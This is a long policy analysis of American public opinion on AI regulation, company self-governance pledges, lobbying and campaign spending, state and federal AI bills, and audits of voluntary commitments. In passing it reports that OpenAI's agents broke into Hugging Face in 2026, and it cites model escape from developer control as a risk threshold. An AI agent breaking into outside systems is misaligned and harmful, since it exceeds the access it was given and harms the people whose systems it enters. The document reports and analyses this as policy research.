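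People's reasons for wanting rules overlap only partly with what developers have promised. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in an Associated Press poll in autumn 2026 said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers. In the Annenberg centre's summer survey, people expected the worst effects on privacy, children's safety online and jobs. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) concludes from a July survey of 1,000 registered voters that voters are most worried about immediate risks to themselves and their families.

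The developers' safety frameworks mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and models that act on their own. The White House accord of September 2026 covers similar ground, which addresses the public's wish for human control but not workers' fear of losing their jobs. If public opinion had shaped these documents, they would probably give more space to jobs and privacy. They seem to reflect the concerns of safety researchers, government officials and the companies' own staff more closely.

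### Trust in companies to regulate themselves

In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 people, 82% said they didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll*. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which commissioned the poll, favours a cautious approach to AI, so the result should be compared with other surveys. The AIMS survey that year provides some support, since only 23% of respondents trusted the makers of large language models to put safety before profits.

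The YouGov interviews ended on 21 July, the day seven companies made their voluntary commitments at the White House. Nearly all the respondents therefore answered before hearing of those pledges. Three years of further promises have not won much confidence. In Gallup's series, the share who trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly rose slowly to 31% in 2025 and then slipped to 27%. Among adults under 30 it dropped from 30% to 20% in a year. (Gallup's question is about businesses in general, most of which use AI without building it.)

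Many people are also suspicious when companies propose rules for themselves. When Verasight asked about regulations that AI companies had suggested for their own industry, 43% of respondents said the proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% said they were designed mainly to protect the public. Another 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% weren't sure. The answer favourable to the companies described them as "genuinely trying to prevent harm", so respondents who merely thought the proposals were sensible may not have chosen it.

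People who distrust executives don't always prefer government. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 whether Congress or the industry should steer AI, men and people over 65 preferred Congress, while women and younger voters thought the industry should monitor its own AI. Many people presumably have little faith in either.

An experiment suggests that people care more about how strict AI rules are than about who writes them. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, put either government or technology companies in charge, and was either national or international. These features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

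Putting safety first raised the chance that people chose a proposal by 12 percentage points, while putting government rather than companies in charge raised it by only about 3. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese preferred government, but Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. For AI in the workplace, respondents as a whole had no preference between the two.

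This leaves companies more room than the 82% figure implies. A voluntary scheme might satisfy many people even if they would rather have a law, but companies would first have to convince them that the scheme was strict, which is difficult.

### What the percentages leave out

Small changes in wording can produce large changes in apparent opinion. In the AIMS survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but when the question was whether people opposed such regulation, 37% said they did. If everyone had a fixed view, at most 29% would have opposed it, so some respondents evidently agree with either wording.

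The treatment of people who are unsure matters too. In June 2026, only 45% of 2,585 respondents to another poll said there was too little government regulation of AI, as Columbia Gorge News (2026) reported, compared with the Annenberg centre's 68% that summer. About 19% of that poll's respondents gave none of the three main answers, whereas nearly everyone in the Annenberg survey chose one. Leaving those people out raises 45% to 56%:

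**45 ÷ (45 + 23 + 13) ≈ 56%**

That narrows the gap but does not close it. The rest may come from differences in the questions or the samples, since the first poll covered registered voters and the second covered all adult citizens.

The same problem can make a small change in opinion look like a large one. In 2023, the AIMS survey found that 49% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, and in 2026 the Associated Press poll found 64%. But 19% of the AIMS respondents were uncertain, while almost nobody in the later poll was. Excluding the uncertain group raises the 2023 figure to about 60%, which removes most of the 15-point rise.

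Polls are also a poor measure of how much people care. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, nearly 8 in 10 voters called AI regulation extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). When Fox News asked voters a month later to describe their feelings about AI in their own words, only about 2% brought up regulation and 5% mentioned jobs (*Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*).

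AI is also a minor issue when people choose what matters most. In Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), 84% of 1,100 likely voters named the economy, immigration, healthcare or threats to democracy as their top issue, which left 16% for all other issues. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either party handles AI better, so a voter who does put AI first has no obvious way to vote on it.

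### Data centres, where opinion became a cost

Opposition to data centres is the clearest case of public opinion creating practical problems for AI companies. The share of Americans against building one in their area rose from 49% in early 2026 to 61% that summer, while their views of AI in general stayed the same. People who used AI almost every day were as opposed as those who never used it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) also reports that people had protested in dozens of states and that New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres.

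A company can more easily ignore a citizen in Ohio who thinks Congress should test AI models than a state that refuses it a permit, because it needs data centres to train and run its models. Residents also know exactly what they object to, such as higher electricity bills, and which official to complain to.

Companies did respond to public pressure. In March 2026, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and others signed a "Ratepayer Protection Pledge", promising to build their own energy infrastructure so that households wouldn't bear the cost, according to RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*. The pledge matches the public complaint much more closely than the safety frameworks do, but the White House announced it, so the companies were also responding to the government.

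Opposition kept growing after March despite the pledge. In Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026), a May poll that seems to refer to the same pledge, 61% of voters wanted Congress to make it binding and 15% thought the voluntary commitment was enough. The poll had no comparison group that hadn't heard of the pledge, so it can't show whether the pledge reduced demand for a law, but the pledge clearly left most of that demand in place.

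### Whether company measures follow opinion

If companies had simply followed public opinion, they would have adopted self-governance measures after public concern about AI rose and relaxed them after it fell. The surveys allow a rough check of this from 2022 onwards.

| Period | Opinion | Company measures |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to August 2023 | Pew's concerned share rises from 38% to 52% | White House commitments in July 2023, with the first safety frameworks later that year |
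| 2023 to 2025 | Pew's share stays at 50–52%; Gallup's "more harm than good" falls from 40% to 31% | Seoul commitments; more companies publish frameworks; Google drops its weapons pledge |
| 2025 to 2026 | Pew's share edges up from 50% to 52%; Gallup's rises from 31% to 39% | OpenAI pauses some training; six companies sign the September accord |

Public opinion and company measures changed at the same time in 2023. This is consistent with opinion driving the measures, but officials and researchers became alarmed in the same months, so their concern may also explain the change.

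Public pressure does not explain the next two years well. Public concern was level or easing, yet companies published more safety frameworks, largely because they had promised to in Seoul. Other decisions are consistent with easing pressure. Google removed its weapons pledge in February 2025, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its framework that May in ways outside observers considered weaker. But Anthropic also applied stricter protections to a new model that month.

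Pauses are the best test of whether public support is enough to make AI companies act. Majorities had favoured a pause since 2023, but OpenAI did not announce its first until August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Pew's measure of concern had risen by only two points in the previous year.

None of these survey series can show whether public pressure led to the companies' earliest measures. Pew first asked its question in November 2021, more than three years after Google published its AI principles and over a year after the companies limited police use of facial recognition. The evidence for public pressure in those years comes from staff letters, audits and street protests.

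Public opinion may still have mattered indirectly, by making politicians more willing to threaten legislation or journalists more interested in accidents. The surveys are consistent with public opinion making criticism more dangerous for companies without determining when they act.

### Whether voluntary action weakens demand for a law

The theory of pre-emption, that companies restrain themselves to avoid a stricter law, only makes sense if restraint can change somebody's mind. Experiments can test whether it does, because researchers randomly choose who hears about a company's voluntary action.

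*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports survey experiments on environmental rules, such as a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink. The researchers tested how voters, activists and government officials, three groups that might press for a law, responded when companies adopted voluntary programmes of their own.

As the theory predicts, relatively modest programmes made all three groups less keen on much stricter government rules. The effect on officials is especially important because they can drop a proposal before the public hears of it. The effects were strongest when every company in the industry took part, which gives companies another reason to prefer joint pledges.

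However, experiments in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) found that news of a company adopting a politically contested practice, such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs, could increase support for a law requiring that practice. The effect depended on people's politics.

The size of the voluntary step may explain the difference. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what the companies were already doing, so an announcement showed that the law was affordable and perhaps that the problem was real. In the experiments of Malhotra and colleagues, the companies did something modest and the law would have gone much further, so people could feel that the problem was being dealt with. Neither team compared the two situations directly. If the explanation is right, a company that wants to prevent a law should do much less than the law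 would require, while one that wants a law to bind its rivals should meet the requirements early and say publicly that it has.

Most AI pledges resemble the modest programmes. In 2023 the companies promised testing while campaigners wanted a pause, and the 2026 accord has auditors but no limit on what they may build. Malhotra and colleagues' result suggests that such pledges could lower demand for stronger rules, though by less when important companies stay out, as Amazon and Microsoft did in 2026.

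No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI companies' pledges change public support for regulation. Researchers could test this simply by telling some people about the accord, telling others nothing, and asking both groups whether Congress should license AI developers.

The closest experiment is in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), in which members of the public and AI researchers imagined working at a technology company whose most advanced model had subjective experience. Some read that the company had safeguards, some that it had none, and some read nothing about safeguards. Support for the project differed clearly between the three versions, so people do take hypothetical safeguards into account. However, the experiment measured support for a company's project, not for a law.

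A survey by Just Capital (2026) found that 55% of Americans thought a pause would increase their trust in AI models. But people are poor at predicting their own reactions, and more trust may not reduce their support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI, although Pauketat reports that trust in the industry predicted views on regulation in the AIMS data.

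### Whether optimistic messages weaken it

A company can also try to reduce demand for regulation by talking about what AI will do for people. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested such a message and a negative one on 2,142 Americans recruited online. Some read that AI could cut energy use and carbon emissions in buildings. Others read that putting AI into every Google search would consume as much electricity as Ireland. Half of each group saw their message attributed to a scientist, and the other half saw it attributed to a news article. A control group read neither message.

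Everyone then answered several questions on a scale from −100 to +100. The control group supported stricter environmental regulation of AI companies fairly strongly, averaging about 42.

| Message | Change in belief that AI helps the environment | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.5 | −4.2 |
| Negative | −29.4 | +5.4 |

According to the paper's summary, positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the evidence for that is thin. The 4.2-point drop was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.069), even on the lenient one-sided test the researchers had planned in advance. Only the version attributed to a news article produced a significant drop, of 6 points. The researchers found that the messenger generally made little difference, so the combined 4.2-point figure is the safer guide. The increase in support after the negative message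 was significant on the one-sided test (p = 0.027).

Even if the results are taken at face value, the effects on support for regulation are small. Both messages changed beliefs roughly five times as much as they changed support for regulation, so someone can become much more hopeful about AI and still want nearly as many rules. After the positive message, average support would still have been about 37 on a scale where zero is neutral.

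Real campaigns repeat their messages for months, which could make them more effective than one paragraph. But the paragraphs came from scientists and journalists, and readers might well discount the same claims from a company that sells AI. Companies also have to compete with bad news, which in this experiment moved opinion at least as much as good news did. If that holds for safety as well as energy, executives who warn about AI add to the demand for regulating their own companies. This gives them a motive to sound more cheerful, as several did about jobs in 2026, though a single cheerful message would probably gain them little.

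## What companies do when binding AI laws are proposed

Calling for regulation costs an executive nothing before the rules are written. Once there is a bill, a company has to decide which clauses it can accept, and changing the others usually means hiring lobbyists, drafting amendments or paying for campaign advertising. These efforts leave records, some of which conflict with what executives have said in speeches.

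### The law in December 2026

No US federal statute requires an AI developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, publish the results, report an accident, admit an outside auditor or get permission before a release. In 2025 Amodei noted that no federal law required the safety disclosures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were making, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September 2026, but that the full House had voted on none of them. At the start of December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported no new laws since Amodei called for a slowdown that autumn.

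General laws on fraud, liability and exports still apply to AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that the federal government can also already stop a model in practice, and cites Anthropic's Fable 5 as a case where it did so in a "terrible ad hoc fashion". The gap in federal law is therefore a lack of fixed duties and procedures more than a lack of power.

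California and the European Union have filled part of it.

| Law | In effect from | Main duties of the largest developers | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | – | None specific to frontier models | No dedicated procedure |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers | None |
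| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Document models; test the most powerful ones, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents | The European Commission can restrict a model or remove it from the market |

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law doesn't require an outside audit or set a minimum level of safety, so a developer can comply by publishing lax standards and following them. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws.

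California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, while the EU can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million.

OpenAI reported its agents' break-in at Hugging Face to the European Commission's AI Office and the public. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* contrasts this with assessments that US state laws may be ill-equipped for such events, though its title suggests that Europe's rules may not be reliable either.

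### Two California bills

The companies' first serious test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. OpenAI told the bill's author that safety rules for frontier models should come from the federal government, because a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Anthropic at first asked for amendments, including the removal of most penalties that could apply before any harm had occurred. After legislators made several of the changes, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk supported the bill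 even though it would have covered his company, xAI. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Amodei later explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why his company had been wary of early legislation. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a law written in advance could easily have produced useless paperwork. This is a reasonable argument for a lighter law, but a less persuasive one for no law at all, which is what the other developers asked for.

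Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The new law dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement but kept the duty to publish. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before he signed it. OpenAI did not, and asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with the state's rules if they followed the EU's code of practice or had a safety agreement with the federal government. After the signing, OpenAI and Meta spoke fairly well of the law.

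The companies were much more relaxed about SB 53 than about SB 1047, largely because it required little that was new. Most of them had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and the law made that compulsory. Anthropic could support it while giving up almost nothing, so its endorsement is weaker evidence of conviction than its qualified support for SB 1047.

### Overriding the states

OpenAI argued against SB 1047 on the grounds that the federal government should write the rules. In March 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, the company proposed that developers work with the federal government voluntarily and in return get relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. It did not ask for a federal law to replace state laws. The proposal is an unusually direct statement of pre-emptive self-regulation.

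On 22 May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Amodei opposed the freeze in a newspaper article and asked for a national transparency standard. The Senate removed the freeze from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, but an executive order can't repeal them.

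Attempts to override state AI laws became milder in 2026. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft led in July to the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for audits and incident reports and end the patchwork of state laws, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes. Trahan's revised version, from the autumn, would leave stronger state laws in place.

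### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, when Congress and California were both considering AI bills. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, though much of that had nothing to do with AI. US disclosure forms show how much a company spent and which bills its lobbyists worked on, but not whether it supported or opposed them.

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license powerful models. The next month *Time* magazine published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in 2022, arguing that the EU should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently "high risk", the category with the strictest duties. The final Act did not. The two positions can be reconciled, since a government could license future models and still regulate existing ones lightly. But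 OpenAI was asking for strict rules in the US, where none had been drafted, and for milder ones in the EU, where a law already had been.

Campaign spending makes a donor's preferences easier to see, because political committees choose candidates.

| Committee | Main known backers | Sum | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | $125 million raised in 2025, by its own account | One light national framework in place of state laws |
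| Meta's committees | Meta | $65 million planned for state races, as reported in February 2026 | State politicians friendly to the AI industry |
| Public First Action | Anthropic, among others | $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026 | Candidates who favour AI safeguards |

These sums predate the main campaign for the November 2026 midterm elections, so they are not final totals. By then, the two industry-friendly efforts had announced more than nine times what Anthropic had given, though Public First Action also had other donors.

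Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the state's frontier AI law. Brockman donated in a personal capacity, so OpenAI isn't responsible for the committee. But he signed the White House accord for OpenAI in September 2026, and two months later he and Altman called for shared limits on superintelligence. He may believe in strict limits that apply everywhere and object only to states setting them. If so, his donations still helped fight the laws nearest to taking effect when no national limits were on offer.

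Anthropic's $20 million went to candidates who might pass laws that bind the company, so the spending is better evidence of its position on such laws than its speeches are. The money also bought influence over what those laws would contain.

### What five companies ask for

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, November 2026) compared the main policy statements of five developers. The companies disagreed most about whether anyone should be able to hold back a model.

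| Company | Who decides on a release | Outside checks | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency, which could test models and block them | Independent assessors, perhaps assigned at random | Override only with a federal law at least as strong as its own proposal |
| OpenAI | An existing federal testing centre; no position on whether it could halt a release | Independent audits, which every state law should require | A bridge to a national standard |
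| Google | Developers certify their own models to a body that industry funds and government supervises | Annual audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process | No explicit position |
| Microsoft | A new regulator, which would license models and data centres | Tests as part of licensing | Its president has criticised the patchwork |
| Meta | No review before release; government access to partly trained models and staff instead | Not mentioned | Not described |

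Meta argued that delaying "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead. Microsoft's position is the strictest apart from Anthropic's, but it comes from a 2023 document, published before any US legislature had come close to licensing a model, so a fairer comparison would need a newer text. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, did tell Axios in late November that there was "no path forward without regulation".

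In March 2025, OpenAI wanted relief from state bills. It later wanted every state law to require audits, safety frameworks and incident reports, an approach it called "reverse federalism." By then California had a law, New York and Illinois had followed, and the proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws had failed. The company may have learned from experience that state laws were tolerable, or accepted that it couldn't prevent them.

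The comparison relies on public statements. Anthropic does well in it, giving the most detail on keeping assessors independent. But the sources didn't include a bill the company had also drafted.

### Anthropic's framework, its bill and its plan

Anthropic published its framework in June 2026, alongside Amodei's essay. The framework covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending, according to Quartz (2026). These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing a lenient one. The Decoder adds that, under the framework, Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strict. Amodei wrote that any override "should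 be surgical". He also wanted Trump's order on voluntary cooperation to make testing compulsory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

On 16 October the news outlet Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthropic told Politico that the text represented the June proposals, in a statement that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes. In some ways it did, but several of the stricter parts were missing or weaker:

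- Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but need no licence. The developer could choose and pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.
- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
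- The Commerce Department would have to prove this to a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes both restrictions.
- State rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports would give way to the federal law, while child safety and civil rights laws would survive.

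Nobody died as a result of the break-in at Hugging Face, and no reported damage came near $1 billion. After an incident like that, the government could have blocked the model only by convincing a judge that far worse harm was imminent.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act as it then stood. A judge deciding whether to block a model would have to weigh the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the bill did not require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim thought the bill's provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research were good.

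Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered in a public post that Mowshowitz reproduces. He said that congressional offices had asked what the framework would look like as legislation, and that the text wasn't everything Anthropic wanted. He also said that the danger thresholds came from California law, and that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse. According to Cimino, some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a bill that didn't limit regulation at either the state or the federal level, and Anthropic thought it had to address their concerns. But he promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, which he called "not precise enough", and to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down.

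Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. Parekh (2026) gives the details in *AI*. Developers would assess a model when they start training it or using it internally, rather than waiting until release. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine it and could block a training run. A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one; VandeHei and Allen put the wait at 60 to 90 days. Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for research, but now preferred to stop a model whose safeguards hadn't kept up with its abilities. Federal law would mainly set a minimum that states could exceed.

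The plan reverses the bill's approach to testing and blocking. The government, or testers it has licensed, would replace unlicensed evaluators, and officials could act without proving that a catastrophe was imminent. Amodei still wants a defined procedure to prevent secretive or arbitrary decisions.

Amodei addressed the contradiction in a post on 7 December, translated in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI"踩刹车"？* (2026). He conceded that the document should never have looked like a finished bill and that its clause on state laws was too broad. He denied that Anthropic had given up on strict regulation and promised that it would support all five principles. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he also said that he had not read the text and that his staff had gone beyond what he intended. That may well be true, but it doesn't help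 the company's case much, because legislators work from the text that lobbyists give them, and this one would still have been circulating without the leak.

### Beside the bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other proposals that were before Congress by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models.

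| Text | Who tests | How the government could stop a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's circulated bill | Evaluators without a licence | Court order, after proof of an imminent catastrophe | Some overridden |
| Amodei's November plan | Government or licensed testers, plus evaluators inside the company | Administrative decision, covering training as well as release | Mostly survive |
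| Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | Survive |
| Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval needed before any release | Survive |
| Draft SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Power to block release; could also limit how fast abilities grow | Survive |

Amodei's plan is closest to the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three bills that deals directly with the pace of development. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. Amodei accepts liability too, and says complying with a safety law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. The draft has one Republican supporter, and most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

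The November plan is an essay. As a bill, it would have been among the strictest proposals in Congress, but publishing principles is easier than backing specific wording against opposition. If Anthropic endorsed the SAFE AI Act or the MONITOR Act, or listed the amendments it wanted, that would be much better evidence of how it responds to proposed binding laws.

### Three motives for wanting a law

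One explanation is that companies want a law because they can't restrain themselves for long while competitors don't. Amodei says, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." His company, Anthropic, has introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve the next, and it delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. The voluntary 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the length he wants the law to impose on everyone. We would expect this gap if waiting puts a company at a disadvantage unless its rivals wait too. The explanation fits OpenAI less well. In its November memo, OpenAI asked for shared limits but, as Parekh notes, named no role for government and no means of enforcement.

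Companies may instead want a weak law to displace a strong one. The best evidence for this is OpenAI's proposal of March 2025 and the state-law clause in Anthropic's bill. Both would have removed existing or likely rules and put less in their place. Google's proposal could have a similar effect if Congress adopted self-certification instead of a power to block models. It is unclear from the timing of Anthropic's retreat whether the company had that aim. It rewrote its position only after public criticism, and by the end of November the midterm elections had given Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January, which made a clause to override state laws much harder to pass.

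Anthropic also had a motive largely unrelated to weakening regulation in general. After its dispute with the Pentagon, it had good reason to want a judge involved before an official could block its models. Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, thinks the company fears rules against Anthropic more than it worries about whether government can enforce rules against everyone. This motive explains the court order but not the unlicensed evaluators, who would make the checks less reliable whoever was in power.

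David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made the third charge when he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, adding that such rules wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks had argued in September that product liability should discipline AI companies and that the government shouldn't have to approve models. Noah (2026), who supports regulation, shares the suspicion of the companies. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* calls Trump foolish for rejecting rules but opposes having Anthropic and OpenAI supply them.

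The thresholds in Anthropic's June framework address much of this objection. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a modest research budget would have no duties. If the duties cost $20 million a year, that would be at most 4% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million line, and at most 2% of research spending for one that qualified by its research budget. Perhaps a dozen large companies would bear the cost, and all could afford it. Sacks would have a stronger case if a later law lowered the thresholds or held a business responsible for every customised version of a large model. Safety advocates want some rules for smaller models, because anyone can download them and remove their protections.

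The larger companies' behaviour also fits the capture theory poorly. If strict rules were an inexpensive way to get rid of small competitors, the richest companies should like them best. Meta and Google could afford these fixed costs as easily as Anthropic could, yet Meta rejects review before release and Google proposes that developers certify themselves. Capture could still take a narrower form, in which the law burdens Anthropic's large rivals. Anthropic already does much of what it proposes, so a law would cost it less than it would cost Meta, much as a ban on CFCs suited DuPont. Whether the public should mind depends on whether the rules make AI safer.

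No single motive fits every company. The need to bind competitors explains more of Anthropic's conduct than the other two motives do, though Anthropic's own bill is the main evidence against this explanation. A wish for weaker law better explains OpenAI's position in 2025 and Meta's spending.

### Whether law was missing, threatened or already coming

The lack of a federal law can't explain when companies restrained themselves, because no such law existed in any year from 2018 to 2026. Google's AI principles are the clearest case of self-governance when no serious bill was pending or expected, and a staff revolt prompted at least part of them.

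Companies made most of their joint promises while a government was threatening or preparing rules. Officials were drafting an executive order when seven companies went to the White House in July 2023, and several frontier AI bills were pending in Congress when six signed the accord of September 2026. The threat was weaker in 2026. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Trump had dismissed calls for regulation and that Republicans in Congress had done little. But states were still legislating, and the president himself had asked for the promises.

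When a law was already on its way, companies mostly prepared for it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft agreed to follow the EU's code of practice, shortly before the legal duties it explains took effect, while Meta refused. Signing such a code is much less voluntary than it sounds, because the law applies either way and the company is only choosing how to comply.

The best counterexample is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections on 22 May 2025, the day the House voted to freeze state AI laws for ten years. The threat of American regulation was about as low as it had been since ChatGPT's release, though European duties were due to take effect ten weeks later. Amodei first called for a slowdown in September 2026, before the midterms, so the election can't have caused the call, though it may have encouraged him to turn it into proposals for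 legislation.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats will control Congress in January, but Trump can veto what they pass, so the states are more likely than Congress to impose new duties over the next two years. It therefore matters a great deal to developers whether a federal bill overrides state laws.

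## Whether companies keep the promises they publish

For most of the period since 2018, no US agency was responsible for checking whether AI companies kept the promises in their principles and frameworks. Universities, non-profits and individual researchers did most of the checking. They began by counting documents and later graded companies against particular promises. By 2026 they were tracing edits to single sentences and reading a company's unpublished evidence.

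### Counting documents

Early inventories showed that publishing AI principles had become normal. One had found 84 sets of guidelines by 2019, and Green notes that none came from Africa or South America.

A count gives equal weight to promises a company could break and statements it could hardly break, such as "AI should be socially beneficial". It also misses changes within a document. An inventory taken in 2018 and another taken in 2025 would each list Google's AI principles once, although Google dropped its pledge on weapons in between.

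A count also cannot show what a company does. Green describes a stalled effort at Twitter to reduce online harassment. An outside researcher who took part came away thinking that Twitter was "more sensitive to deflecting criticism than in solving the problem", an impression nobody could have got from Twitter's published values.

### Grading companies on the White House commitments

The commitments companies made at the White House in 2023 were specific enough to check, at least in part. A year later, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked instead for public evidence, covering all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024, when Apple joined.

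The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently graded every company, agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint body on safety.

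Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%. Many got full marks only because they don't make sound or images. The eight companies that do averaged 84%, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft. The average score is 17% in the paper's summary and 23% in its main text. The figures differ because Palantir has a zero in the text but full marks in the table of results. On either figure, most companies showed no public evidence of keeping this promise.

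That does not prove they broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may guard its models well without saying how. Secrecy is harder to justify for their promise to reward outsiders who report flaws in their systems, because such a reward works only if people have heard of it. Yet the average for that commitment was 34%.

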